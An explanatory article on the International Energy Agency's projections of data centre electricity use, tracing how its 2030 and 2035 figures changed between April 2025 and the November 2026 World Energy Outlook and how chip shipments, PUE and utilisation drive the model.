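# The IEA's data centre electricity projections, from Energy and AI (April 2025) to the World Energy Outlook of November 2026

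## The IEA's reports and how it measures data centre electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris that collects energy statistics and models future supply and demand. Governments created it after the oil shock of 1973, and it now has 32 member countries. Since April 2025 it has published detailed projections of electricity use by data centres, the buildings full of computers that run artificial intelligence (AI) and most other online services.

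The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity. The United States, China and Europe account for about 85% of data centre use. Grid planners need to know early how fast demand will grow, because a data centre can be running within two to three years, while a new transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight. They are therefore interested in projections for 2030, and in April 2026 the IEA put that year's use at about 950 TWh.

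### Publications and scenarios

The agency's main publication is the World Energy Outlook, a study of the whole energy system in which data centres are one of many sources of demand. It has appeared every year since 1998, according to the IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025). The latest edition came out on 19 November 2026.

The IEA has published two special reports that cover data centres at length. *Energy and AI* (April 2025) used a new global model of data centre demand, and *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (April 2026) updated the central projection. Both have "World Energy Outlook Special Report" on the cover, so readers can easily mistake their figures for the Outlook's, but they are separate publications with their own dates and their own set of cases.

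The IEA also publishes a series on power systems and markets called *Electricity*. *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026), the IEA's press release for the 2026 edition, describes forecasts of demand, supply and emissions for the five years to 2030. A mid-year update has a shorter horizon. In *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), the IEA forecast that world demand would grow by 3.6% in 2026.

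The IEA itself uses the word "forecast" there, but rejects it for the Outlook. A forecast is what the forecaster expects to happen, while a projection is what a model yields if stated assumptions hold. For example, the IEA can calculate what would happen if governments froze their energy laws without expecting them to do so. The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026), which documents the model behind the Outlook, warns readers not to take any single scenario as a forecast. All the scenarios start from the same data and share the same paths for population and economic growth. They differ mainly in what governments do and how quickly new technology spreads.

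The Current Policies Scenario assumes that governments change nothing beyond the energy policies that were firmly in place in August 2026, and that new technologies spread rather slowly. The Stated Policies Scenario also includes policies that are "firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force", according to Evans (2026) in *IEA*, a guide to the new edition for the website Carbon Brief. For example, in both scenarios of the 2025 edition, Japan's efficiency standard brings the fuel consumption of new cars to about 4 litres per 100 km by 2030. Consumption then stays at 4 litres under Current Policies but falls to about 3 by 2050 under Stated Policies. Neither scenario assumes that governments will meet aspirational goals such as those of the Paris Agreement. For the Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario, the modellers start from an energy sector with no net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050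 and work back to what would have to happen first.

The Base Case, the central projection in both special reports, is separate from these three scenarios. The IEA defines it by "current regulatory conditions and industry projections". Its regulatory assumptions resemble those of Current Policies, but its main input is the number of servers that the computer industry expects to ship. Three alternatives to the Base Case vary assumptions such as the pace of AI adoption. An Outlook figure for 2030 may therefore differ from the Base Case figure because the assumptions differ or because the IEA has revised its view, and readers can tell which only from the IEA's own text.

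The choice of Outlook scenario may matter less for data centres than for cars or coal. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, part of the 2025 Outlook, gives a single growth figure for data centres, a tripling by 2035, without tying it to a scenario.

The IEA does, however, give the Base Case more weight than its other cases. In April 2026 it defended the Base Case as "a balanced assessment" of the momentum in AI and of the financial and physical obstacles to building, which is close to a statement of what the agency expects.

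### What counts as a data centre

A data centre houses servers, storage systems and networking equipment in racks, together with the machinery that keeps them working. The IEA gives typical shares of electricity use for the main parts:

| Part | What it does | Share of the site's electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Process and store data | About 60% on average |
| Storage systems | Hold and back up data centrally | About 5% |
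| Networking equipment | Connects the machines and directs traffic | Up to 5% |
| Cooling and humidity control | Keeps the equipment in working conditions | About 7% at efficient sites, over 30% at inefficient ones |
| Batteries and backup generators | Carry the site through power cuts | Rarely in use |

The IEA groups the rest as "other infrastructure", a category that includes lighting and office equipment for staff on the site.

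The IEA's total for data centre electricity consumption covers three types of site. Enterprise data centres, which a business or institution runs for its own use, hold about 28% of capacity. Colocation and service provider sites, whose owners rent out space, or space and computers together, hold about 36%. Hyperscale data centres, the huge facilities of companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, hold about 37%. The IEA counts only hyperscale and colocation sites in its project pipeline, the list of data centres that developers plan to build, so pipeline capacity, unlike total consumption, leaves out enterprise sites.

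The IEA's figures for data centres include all electricity used inside the building, whether the servers are training an AI model or processing a payroll. They exclude the electricity that phones and laptops use to run AI models, which the IEA discusses separately.

In its definitions for *Energy and AI*, the IEA neither includes cryptocurrency mining nor rules it out. Its totals probably exclude mining. None of its three types of site describes a mining operation, and mining is missing from its list of what has driven consumption since 2017 (cloud computing, online media, social media and AI). The IEA also builds its estimate from shipments of servers, while Bitcoin miners use single-purpose hardware. Some published totals for the sector do include mining, so the difference between one of those and the IEA's 415 TWh is not a reliable measure of growth or decline.

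### Units and ratios

News reports usually give the size of a data centre in gigawatts (GW), a unit of power, which is the rate at which equipment can draw electricity. The IEA gives consumption in terawatt-hours (TWh), a unit of energy, which is the amount drawn over a period. A data centre that draws 1 GW continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh.

Few sites run at full power all year. The IEA reports that India had 2 GW of installed data centre capacity in June 2024, which would use about 17.5 TWh a year at full power. The IEA estimates India's actual consumption at around 9 TWh, about half as much. The ratio is rough, because both figures are rounded and capacity was growing during the year, but it shows that multiplying announced gigawatts by 8.76 can greatly overstate consumption. Announcements can inflate the estimate further because they often give the maximum designed capacity, which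 is what the site could hold if its owner filled every rack. Owners usually fill a new site gradually, and many never fill it.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity used by its computing equipment. At a PUE of 2, cooling and other overheads use as much electricity as the computing equipment. The IEA gives a PUE of about 2 for enterprise sites and just under 1.15 for hyperscale ones. PUE doesn't measure how much useful work the equipment does, so a data centre full of idle servers can have a low PUE.

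For electricity use, the relevant measure of utilisation is the average power that equipment draws as a share of its rated maximum. The IEA's "utilisation rate" is instead the share of available computing resources in use. The IEA puts this below 20% on average in smaller, less efficient enterprise sites and at up to 50% in hyperscale ones. The two measures differ because a server draws power even when idle. Idle power was around 60% of the rated maximum in 2010 and is around 35% in modern servers.

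Suppose, as a rough approximation, that a server's power rises in a straight line from its idle level to its maximum as the work increases. A modern server at 50% of its computing capacity then draws 35% plus half of the remaining 65%, or about 68% of its maximum power. A server from 2010 at 20% of capacity draws 60% plus a fifth of the remaining 40%, which is also 68%, even though the modern server is using two and a half times as large a share of its computing capacity. Treating the IEA's utilisation rate as a share of rated power therefore gives too low an estimate of electricity use.

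The installed base is all the servers in operation in a given year, which is past shipments minus retirements. Electricity use depends on this stock, not just the year's sales, because a server shipped in 2022 still draws power in 2025 unless its owner has scrapped it. The IEA estimates that the stock grew 4% a year from 2005 to 2015 and 8% a year from 2015 to 2023. In outline, a year's electricity use is the rated power of the installed base multiplied by utilisation, the 8,760 hours in a year and PUE.

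### Why even the current year is an estimate

According to the IEA, every global figure for data centres' past electricity consumption is a modelled estimate. Data centres have electricity meters, but nobody collects the readings for the whole world, and very few governments require operators to publish comprehensive figures.

Company reports supply only part of the missing data. The IEA puts the combined consumption of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at 110 TWh in 2024, about a quarter of its world total, but it had to work out Amazon's share from figures on water demand. When it published its world estimate of 485 TWh for 2025 in April 2026, it had no reported data for that year from any of the four. Colocation companies largely do not report their data centre consumption, and the IEA acknowledges substantial gaps in the data for China, which accounts for around a quarter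 of the world total.

Modellers therefore have to calculate the total from server counts and ratios, all of which are uncertain. Some consultancies and property firms count the capacity a site could hold, while others count what is installed. Detailed data on installed capacity are available only through expensive subscriptions. There is little information on shipments and stocks of accelerated servers, which are built around AI chips and use a lot of power, and an error in those figures changes the total considerably. The IEA notes that several recent studies use outdated or oversimplified values for PUE.

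A small change in average PUE can noticeably change the estimate of total electricity use. If servers, storage and networking take about 70% of a typical site's electricity, then computing equipment used roughly 290 of the 415 TWh in 2024, and the implied average PUE is about 1.4. Changing that average by 0.1 changes the world total by about 29 TWh, more than the IEA's estimate for all the data centres in Japan, which is less than 20 TWh.

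Published estimates for the same past year therefore vary widely. The IEA defends its figure by arguing that careful work with several kinds of source tends to converge, and it cites a 2025 comparison by the researchers George Kamiya and Vlad Coroamă, whose results broadly agree with its estimate. This is decent support but not entirely independent, because Kamiya contributed to the analysis and drafting of *Energy and AI* and Coroamă was one of its reviewers.

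In April 2026 the IEA reported that data centre demand had grown by 17% in 2025, in line with its projections. But the 2025 figure is itself an estimate that relies on server shipments, as the projection did, so the agreement mainly shows that the industry shipped about as many servers as it had expected to. If the IEA has the average PUE or the utilisation wrong, both figures could contain the same error, and comparing them would not reveal it. A comparison with meter readings would have been a real test of the model.

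## How the published figures changed between 2024 and November 2026

Between April 2025 and April 2026, the IEA's central projection for data centre electricity use in 2030 rose by half a percent, from about 945 TWh to about 950 TWh. The difference is probably due to rounding, since the data tables in the April 2026 report still give 945 TWh. Press reports of the World Energy Outlook of November 2026 give roughly 1,000 TWh, which could reflect a real increase of 5% or 6%, or just coarser rounding.

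The April 2025 figures below come mostly from *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of the IEA's *Energy and AI*, and the April 2026 figures from its *Key Questions on Energy and AI*. The IEA first published three of the headline findings in April 2026, not in the November outlook: 485 TWh in 2025, 950 TWh in 2030, and a tripling for AI-focused data centres. The table starts with *Electricity 2024*, which counted cryptocurrency mining together with data centres.

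| Publication | Date | Scenario | Starting point | 2030 | 2035 | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Electricity 2024* | January 2024 | Forecast to 2026 only: 620 to 1,050 TWh | 460 TWh in 2022, including cryptocurrency | – | – | Almost 2% in 2022 |
| *Energy and AI* | April 2025 | Base Case | 415 TWh in 2024 | 945 TWh | About 1,200 TWh | Just under 3% in 2030 |
| World Energy Outlook 2025 | November 2025 | Not tied to one scenario | – | – | Triple the starting level | – |
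| *Key Questions* | April 2026 | Base Case | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh in the text, 945 TWh in the data tables | 1,193 TWh | Around 3% in 2030 |
| World Energy Outlook 2026 | November 2026 | Stated Policies | – | Roughly 1,000 TWh | – | About 3% in 2030 (calculated) |

The last share is calculated from the IEA's forecast of world electricity consumption. According to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, the agency expects the total to rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030. The lower data centre projection, 945 TWh, is 2.8% of the 2030 total and would account for about 8.5% of the growth in world demand from 2025 to 2030. The higher one, 1,000 TWh, is 3.0% of the total and would account for about 9.5% of the growth. Both projections are therefore consistent with the IEA's usual phrases, "around 3%" of demand and "less than 10%" of growth.

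A published projection can change for three reasons:

- **New base year.** The modellers start from a more recent year. The end point can stay where it was, but the increase still to come is smaller.
- **New growth rate.** The modellers assume faster or slower growth, so the end point moves.
- **New boundary.** The modellers count different things, which changes the figures for past years as well as future ones.

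Only a new growth rate means that the agency has changed its view of how fast the sector will grow.

### From 460 TWh in 2022 to 415 TWh in 2024

Data centres' electricity use grew quickly between 2022 and 2024, although the figure for 2024 in *Energy and AI* is lower than the figure for 2022 in *Electricity 2024*. Most of the apparent fall occurs because *Energy and AI* excludes cryptocurrencies. *Electricity 2024* attributed about 110 of its 460 TWh to them, which leaves 350 TWh for data centres in 2022.

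Even with cryptocurrency mining excluded from the old estimate, the later reports imply a slightly lower figure for 2022. The IEA estimated in April 2025 that data centre consumption had grown by 12% a year over the previous five years. Working back at that rate from 415 TWh in 2024 gives about 330 TWh in 2022, which is about 130 TWh below the old estimate. Mining accounts for about 110 TWh of the difference. The other 20 TWh or so would come from re-estimating the same data centres with the IEA's new model.

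*Electricity 2024* also gave a central figure of just over 800 TWh for 2026, in the middle of a very wide range. That figure now looks too high. If data centres' electricity use grows in 2026 at the average rate in the April 2026 projection, it will reach about 555 TWh. Adding 110 TWh for cryptocurrency mining, assuming it has stayed at its 2022 level, gives about 665 TWh, which is within the range but near the bottom. This is only one case, but it is a counterexample to the idea that the IEA always underestimates data centres' electricity use.

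### Why 945 and 950 TWh are probably the same number

The text of *Key Questions* gives "around 950 TWh" for 2030, while its data tables put the Base Case at 945 TWh. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post by a former US State Department official who had peer-reviewed the 2025 report, describes the move from 945 to 950 TWh as a marginal upgrade rather than as rounding. The official found only one significant revision in the new report, a cut to the near-term part of the highest case.

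The regional figures support the rounding explanation. In April 2025 the IEA projected that annual consumption would rise between 2024 and 2030 by around 240 TWh in the United States, around 175 TWh in China and more than 45 TWh in Europe. The tables of April 2026 give increases of 243, 175 and 46 TWh. A real increase of 5 TWh in the world total would therefore have had to come nearly all from outside the three largest markets. The estimate for 2024 is also almost the same, at 415 TWh in one report and 416 TWh in the other, so there is no sign that the boundary changed.

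At this scale, 5 TWh is a small amount. A single site drawing 0.57 GW all year would use that much, and several companies are planning larger sites.

The IEA acknowledged that booming investment and growing project pipelines "would appear to point to an upward revision". Its unchanged number therefore implies that it expects two large changes since 2025, more investment and tighter bottlenecks, to roughly cancel out by 2030.

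### How "more than double" became "double"

The IEA says its 2025 projection was for consumption to "more than double" by 2030. *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the press release for the April 2026 report, says consumption is "set to double by 2030". The second projection sounds lower only because the agency changed the base year.

The average annual growth rate is the nth root of the end figure divided by the starting figure, minus one, where n is the number of years. For the 2025 projection, 945 divided by 415 is 2.28. The sixth root of 2.28 is 1.147, so growth averages 14.7% a year. The table gives the same calculation for the other pairs of figures.

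| Start | End | Years | Multiple | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 415 TWh in 2024 | 945 TWh in 2030 | 6 | 2.28 | 14.7% |
| 485 TWh in 2025 | 945 TWh in 2030 | 5 | 1.95 | 14.3% |
| 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh in 2030 | 5 | 1.96 | 14.4% |
| 485 TWh in 2025 | 1,000 TWh in 2030 | 5 | 2.06 | 15.6% |

Consumption grew by 17% in 2025, from 415 to 485 TWh. The original multiple of 2.28 included that growth, so the multiple for the remaining five years is 1.95 (2.28 divided by 1.17). It will shrink again next year. If consumption reaches 555 TWh in 2026 and the IEA keeps its figure of 945 TWh for 2030, the remaining increase will be about 70%, which a headline writer could easily present as a sharp cut in the projection.

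The 2030 total in TWh is a much safer basis for comparing reports than the growth multiple, which depends on the starting year. *Key Questions* uses two starting years. Its executive summary has consumption rising from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, while a later chapter has it rising from around 415 TWh in 2024 to the same total.

### Growth in 2025 as a check on the 2025 projection

Data centre electricity use grew 17% in 2025, well above the 3% growth in world electricity demand. The IEA said the 17% growth was in line with its projections. At a steady 14.7% a year, the April 2025 projection would have reached 476 TWh in 2025, and the agency's estimate of 485 TWh is 9 TWh, or 2%, higher. The gap may not be a forecasting error, because the model follows expected server shipments year by year, so projected demand need not grow at a steady rate.

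The 17% growth figure for 2025 is rounded up slightly. The data tables, which put 2024 consumption at 416 TWh, give 16.6%, and elsewhere in *Key Questions* the IEA writes "more than 15%". The tables also put 2023 consumption at 360 TWh, which makes growth in 2024 15.6%. Consumption therefore grew faster in both years than the 14.3% a year that the Base Case projects after 2025, so the unchanged 2030 figure implies a modest slowdown. At 17% a year, consumption would reach about 1,060 TWh in 2030, more than in the IEA's highest case.

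Company reports would be a more independent check than another estimate based on server shipments, but they only run to 2024, so they can't confirm the figure for 2025. In 2024 the combined consumption of four major hyperscale companies rose by 20%, while the IEA's world total rose by 15.6%. It is plausible that the total grew more slowly, since it includes many slow-growing enterprise sites.

The world total also hides large regional differences. This table uses the April 2026 data, with growth rates calculated from them.

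| Region | 2024 (TWh) | 2025 (TWh) | Growth in 2025 | 2030 (TWh) | Average growth needed, 2025 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 416 | 485 | 17% | 945 | 14% a year |
| United States | 183 | 224 | 22% | 426 | 14% a year |
| China | 102 | 117 | 15% | 277 | 19% a year |
| Europe | 68 | 72 | 6% | 114 | 10% a year |

The United States accounted for about 60% of the world's growth in data centre electricity use in 2025, and its growth could slow considerably and still reach the level projected for 2030. China and Europe both have to grow faster to reach theirs. If China only keeps up its 2025 growth rate, it will use about 230 TWh in 2030, about 45 TWh less than projected, and other regions would have to make up the difference for the world total to match the projection.

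The projection for China may still be right, because one year is a short period and the IEA divides the world total among regions mainly according to a market research firm's breakdown of server sales. But the 17% figure matches the projection better than the regional figures behind it do, at least assuming steady growth.

### The figures for 2035

The 2035 figure has hardly changed either. Khattak's *AI’s energy hunger redraws map of global power demand* gives about 1,200 TWh for the Base Case of the 2025 report, and the IEA's April 2026 table gives 1,193 TWh.

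The World Energy Outlook of November 2025 projected that data centre consumption would triple by 2035. Three times the 2024 level is about 1,245 TWh, close to the Base Case, so the tripling is probably the same projection, rounded. Tripling the 2025 level, estimated in April 2026 at 485 TWh, would give 1,455 TWh, which is much too high, at more than a fifth above the Base Case.

The 2035 figure is less certain than the 2030 one. The industry projections of server shipments used in the model cover only about five years, and the IEA calls its 2035 figures "exploratory". In the Base Case, consumption rises by an average of 92 TWh a year from 2025 to 2030 but only 50 TWh a year from 2030 to 2035, so annual growth drops from 14% to under 5%. The IEA has not changed its 2035 figure, but says it is more likely to be too low than too high, because growth after 2030 could exceed the projection as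 bottlenecks ease and people use AI for more energy-intensive work.

### Is 1,000 TWh an upward revision?

Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026) gives a 2030 figure of roughly 1,000 TWh for the Stated Policies Scenario of the November 2026 Outlook. Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) also gives approximately 1,000 TWh, "double the current level". Because the two articles agree, the round number probably comes from the IEA's own text rather than a journalist's rounding.

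A projection of exactly 1,000 TWh would be 5% above the 950 TWh in the text of the April report and 6% above the 945 TWh in its tables. If the IEA rounded to the nearest hundred, the unrounded projection could be anywhere from 950 to 1,050 TWh. The word "double" fits both 950 TWh, which is 1.96 times the 2025 level, and 1,000 TWh, which is 2.06 times. The 70% rise in emissions can't be used to work out the unrounded figure either, because emissions depend on the mix of power plants as well as on consumption.

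The IEA's statements earlier in the year are the best evidence that November's central figure of 1,000 TWh is rounded. In April, the agency wrote that bottlenecks were making the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. In slides from June, it still described its central outlook to 2030 as close to the 2025 trajectory. Its highest April case, Lift-Off, reached 1,008 TWh in 2030, so a true central figure of 1,000 TWh would mean the IEA had moved almost all the way to that case within seven months. The agency also sometimes rounds generously, as in *Key Questions*, where it calls 485 TWh "almost 500".

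Evans reports that the main scenarios of the 2026 Outlook changed little from the year before, despite the energy crisis that followed the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. This adds only very weak support for the rounding explanation, because an extra 55 TWh would be less than 0.2% of world electricity demand in 2030. The IEA could have raised its data centre figure by 6% without visibly changing a scenario for the whole energy system.

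However, ordinary rounding doesn't turn 945 into 1,000, because 945 to the nearest hundred is 900. The IEA would have had to round first to 950 and then again to 1,000, or be unusually loose with a number it had given to the nearest 5 TWh in 2025. The growth needed to reach 1,000 TWh is also in line with recent years. Consumption would have to grow by 15.6% a year from 2025, the same rate as in 2024 and slightly below that of 2025. There was already reason to raise the projection in April, when the largest technology companies were planning to increase their capital spending by 75% in 2026.

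The change may also combine a small increase with rounding. For example, a Stated Policies figure of 975 TWh would be a rise of about 3%, and most writers would call it "roughly 1,000". That would fit both the IEA's caution in April and June and its use of a rounder number in November.

If the increase is real, it most likely reflects a higher projected growth rate, either because the IEA has changed its view or because the Stated Policies Scenario differs from the Base Case. A change in what the figure includes is a poor explanation. Adding cryptocurrency mining at its 2022 level to the Base Case would give about 1,055 TWh, which is rather high for "roughly 1,000". Extra energy demand from AI-driven economic growth is also an unlikely cause, because the IEA wrote in April that the Outlook's scenarios include the electricity used by data centres but leave out that extra demand.

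The practical difference is small. At the Base Case growth rate, data centre consumption would grow from 945 to 1,000 TWh in about five months. Even if the whole increase is real, under the November projection the sector would reach 945 TWh in mid-2030 instead of late 2030.

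## AI chips and AI-focused data centres

The IEA's projection for 2030 depends above all on how many AI chips manufacturers ship. Data centres designed mainly for AI used roughly 150 TWh in 2025, about 30% of the sector's total. The April 2026 Base Case projects that they will use around 465 TWh in 2030. This implies average growth of about 25% a year, down from 50% in 2025. The IEA described its chip assumptions differently in 2025 and 2026, but both versions imply almost the same amount of equipment in 2030.

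### From server shipments to electricity use

The IEA's model is "bottom-up": it counts machines and adds up their electricity use instead of extrapolating past totals. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California developed the method over the past two decades. As the IEA describes it, the calculation for servers runs roughly as follows:

1. Start with the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year, using sales data for past years and industry projections for future ones.
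2. Add up the shipments and subtract the servers that owners have retired. The result is the installed base.
3. Multiply the installed base by the rated power of each kind of server.
4. Multiply by utilisation and by the 8,760 hours in a year.
5. Multiply by PUE to include cooling and other overheads.

In one line:

Electricity use = servers in operation × rated power × utilisation × 8,760 hours × PUE

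The IEA estimates storage and networking equipment separately and adds them before the last step. It does the whole calculation for enterprise, colocation and hyperscale sites in each region, then sums the results.

The following example uses assumed values, not the IEA's. One million AI chips rated at 1.2 kilowatts (kW) each have a combined rated power of 1.2 GW. At 60% utilisation, they would draw 0.72 GW on average and use 6.3 TWh over the 8,760 hours in a year. In buildings with a PUE of 1.2, cooling and other overheads would bring the annual total to about 7.6 TWh.

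The same arithmetic reproduces the IEA's published 945 TWh to within 1 TWh. The IEA's tables for the April 2026 Base Case show 174 GW of computing equipment in 2030, and the electricity figures imply that this equipment draws 48% of its rated power on average. Multiplying 174 GW by 8,760 hours, 48% and a PUE of 1.29 gives 944 TWh.

The 48% average covers servers ranging from busy AI clusters to nearly idle office machines. For each type of site, the IEA calculates a server's average power from its idle power, its maximum power and the share of its computing capacity in use. It assumes, as in the idle-server example above, that power rises in a straight line with use. The IEA also distinguishes the maximum power a server draws in operation from its rated maximum. It notes that this difference matters most for accelerated servers, so a site full of AI chips may never draw the combined rated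 maximum of its servers.

Outsiders can't rebuild the projection from the beginning, because several inputs are missing from the April 2026 report:

- **Shipments.** The IEA shows shipments of AI chips only as an index, with 2025 set to 1. The underlying numbers come from commercial data providers, mainly IDC and Omdia.
- **Lifetimes.** The IEA takes server lifetimes from US estimates but doesn't state them in years.
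- **Utilisation of accelerated servers.** The tables give average load by region and type of site, not by type of server.

The IEA also applies US estimates of server power, idle power and utilisation to the rest of the world. This is reasonable given the lack of data, but China accounts for about a quarter of consumption. If Chinese operators keep their servers longer or leave more of them idle, the model will not reflect the difference.

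### Shipments, stock and lifetimes

*Energy and AI* (IEA, 2025) projected that electricity use would grow by 30% a year for accelerated servers and 9% a year for conventional servers from 2024 to 2030. These rates are for electricity use, not the number of servers sold.

The total rated power of accelerated servers grows almost fivefold over the same six years, which is also about 30% a year. For conventional servers, capacity grows 1.8-fold and electricity use only about 1.7-fold, because the IEA expects new models to waste less power when idle. It sees little room for similar savings in accelerated servers, which are already busy most of the time.

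In the 2025 Base Case, accelerated servers make up less than 10% of all servers in 2030 but use nearly half of server electricity, if the IEA's growth rates are applied to its 2024 figures.

The April 2026 report gives annual shipments of AI chips rather than the capacity in use, so the two reports' growth figures are not directly comparable. The table shows both. The figure for conventional data centres comes from slides the IEA presented in June 2026.

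| | April 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 to 2030 | 2025 to 2030 |
| AI chips | Capacity of accelerated servers in use grows almost fivefold | Annual shipments of AI chips grow 2.2-fold |
| Conventional computing | Capacity of conventional servers grows 1.8-fold | Electricity use of conventional data centres grows about 40% |
| AI-focused data centres | Consumption more than quadruples | Consumption more than triples |
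| Total installed capacity in 2030, including cooling | Around 225 GW | 226 GW |

A 2.2-fold rise in shipments over five years is growth of 17% a year, well below the 25% a year that the IEA projects for the electricity use of AI-focused data centres. The two rates are compatible because electricity use depends on the installed base, which would keep growing even if shipments stayed flat, as long as new servers outnumbered retired ones.

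As a simple model, suppose that shipments grew by 50% a year up to 2025, that they grow by 17% a year afterwards (a 2.2-fold rise by 2030), and that every server lasts exactly five years. The installed base in 2030 is then 3.2 times as large as in 2025. If shipments before 2025 grew by 30% a year instead, the multiple is 2.6, because more of the older servers are still running in 2025. The 2.2-fold rise in shipments should therefore roughly triple consumption, although rising power per chip would push the increase higher.

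Growth in the installed base also depends on how long servers last. If shipments grew by 50% a year before 2025, the installed base grows 2.9-fold with a four-year lifetime and 3.4-fold with a six-year lifetime. For the same sales, 31% more servers are running in 2030 if they last six years rather than four.

The IEA's projections already include longer server lifetimes. In the 2025 Base Case, the number of servers rises by more than 60% by 2030, and about a third of the increase comes from owners keeping servers for longer. This probably increases electricity use less than it increases the number of servers, because the extra servers are old and most are conventional models with low power ratings.

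AI chips may not stay in use as long as the IEA assumes. An owner short of electricity may scrap a working chip to free up power for a newer one that does more computing per watt. But a shortage of new chips gives owners a reason to keep old ones. The IEA doesn't publish separate lifetimes for accelerated and conventional servers, so readers can't tell how it weighs these possibilities.

The industry projections also have a limited range, since the IDC data behind both reports stop at 2028. In 2025 the IEA simply continued the trend after that year. In 2026 it also had newer projections from Omdia, and its shipment growth to 2030 is in line with them. The estimate for 2029 and 2030 is therefore better sourced, though the total has hardly changed.

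### Power per chip and per rack

AI chips draw much more power than they did a few years ago, and manufacturers pack more of them into each rack. The IEA illustrates this with products from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips:

| Nvidia design | Power per chip | Chips per rack | Power per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (2020) | About 400 watts | 32 | About 13 kW |
| Blackwell (current in April 2026) | 1,000 watts | 72 | 130 kW |
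| Rubin (announced) | – | – | 600 kW |

According to the IEA, the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and is set to rise a further fourfold by 2027. A rack the size of a large refrigerator would then have the same peak electricity demand as about 65 households. Manufacturers put chips close together to let them exchange data quickly and work as a single computer.

The 11-fold figure is probably too high. The IEA says its rack figures include ordinary processors, networking and storage, but 32 Ampere chips at 400 watts each use 12.8 of the 13 kW given for 2020, so that figure seems to leave out most of the other equipment. In a Blackwell rack, the other equipment accounts for 58 of the 130 kW. Counting only the AI chips, power per rack rose from 12.8 to 72 kW, or 5.6-fold.

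Even a correct figure for rack density is little help in estimating total electricity use, because the formula for total use doesn't include the number of racks. If an operator moves chips from ten racks into one, density rises tenfold but the chips use the same amount of electricity. Density does affect how builders design the cooling and power supply, and it can make an existing building unsuitable for new equipment.

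The formula uses power per chip, but published figures cover different amounts of equipment. In 2025 the IEA noted that a server with eight accelerators can be rated at more than 10 kW, or more than 1.25 kW per chip. The table shows how the choice of figure changes the illustrative result for one million chips, with utilisation at 60% and PUE at 1.2.

| What the power figure includes | kW per chip | TWh a year for one million chips |
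|---|---|---|
| An Ampere chip alone | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| A Blackwell chip alone | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| A share of an eight-chip server rated at 10 kW | 1.25 | 7.9 |
| A share of a full Blackwell rack | 1.8 | 11.4 |

Multiplying chip sales by the power rating of the chip alone would leave out over 40% of the power a Blackwell rack uses. A new chip can also draw more power without changing the electricity needed for a given amount of computing, if it does proportionally more work. The IEA's model is based on the number of machines rather than the tasks they perform, so a more efficient chip lowers the projection only if it leads customers to buy fewer chips or run them less.

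The IEA also expects the mix of servers to shift towards larger ones. In the 2025 Base Case, servers with eight accelerators make up a significant share of accelerated servers by 2030. They have a higher power rating than servers with two accelerators, which are rated at less than 2 kW. This shift is one reason total capacity grows faster than the number of servers.

### The memory shortage

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked so that they can deliver data quickly. A shortage of this memory developed in the second half of 2025, and the IEA expects it to last through at least the end of 2027. The IEA takes that timing from IDC, which also supplies server shipment data for the IEA's model, so the estimate is not an independent check on the shipment projections.

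Demand for memory grew suddenly because each new generation of AI systems needs far more of it. The IEA reports that leading systems had less than 150 gigabytes in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. High-bandwidth memory uses three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as conventional memory, so manufacturers that switch to it produce less memory overall.

Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Stocks fell from almost four months of supply in late 2024 to about three weeks in late 2025. Manufacturers are building new factories, but each takes about two years to start production. The war in the Middle East added another risk by cutting helium exports from Qatar, which had supplied about a third of the world's supply. Chip factories use helium for cooling and have no equally good substitute.

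The main question for electricity use is whether the shortage limits the Base Case or only the faster cases. The IEA cites analysts who estimate that current production of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. The IEA describes this as broadly in line with its Base Case, in which additions of accelerated servers reach about 20 GW a year by 2030.

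A limit of 25 GW a year still allows rapid growth. If manufacturers shipped that much in both 2026 and 2027, the 50 GW of servers would use about 315 TWh a year at 60% utilisation and a PUE of 1.2. That is as much as the Base Case adds at AI-focused data centres in the five years to 2030. At 48% utilisation, the servers would use about 250 TWh a year.

Memory alone therefore can't explain why the Base Case isn't higher. Manufacturers may ship well below the limit in 2026 and 2027, owners may retire many older chips, or servers may draw much less than their rated power. Some servers may also have to wait for a building with a grid connection. The IEA doesn't publish yearly shipments in a form that shows how much each factor contributes.

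The shortage makes a much faster rise before 2028 less likely, and the IEA has moved its high case closer to the Base Case for the years to 2030. But new memory factories could remove the limit fairly quickly after 2027, so the shortage is weaker evidence against a higher figure for 2030.

### AI-focused data centres, accelerated servers and AI workloads

Articles about "AI electricity use" may refer to any of three quantities, and the differences between them are large.

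| Quantity | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI workloads | All computing for AI, on any machine | Other computing, even on AI chips |
| Accelerated servers | Everything that servers with AI chips do | AI on conventional servers, and cooling |
| AI-focused data centres | All electricity used at sites with large numbers of AI chips | AI at other sites and on phones and laptops |

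Nobody has a reliable global figure for AI workloads. The IEA explains that there are no comprehensive data on what data centres are computing, and that companies renting out space often can't see what their customers run. Definitions also vary, and some estimates leave out older kinds of AI. AI workloads will be even harder to separate from other computing as AI becomes part of ordinary software such as search engines.

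Analysts therefore often use accelerated servers as a proxy. These accounted for 24% of server electricity and 15% of all data centre electricity in 2024, or about 62 TWh. The proxy is imprecise because scientists also use accelerated servers for simulations unrelated to AI, and some AI models run on conventional servers.

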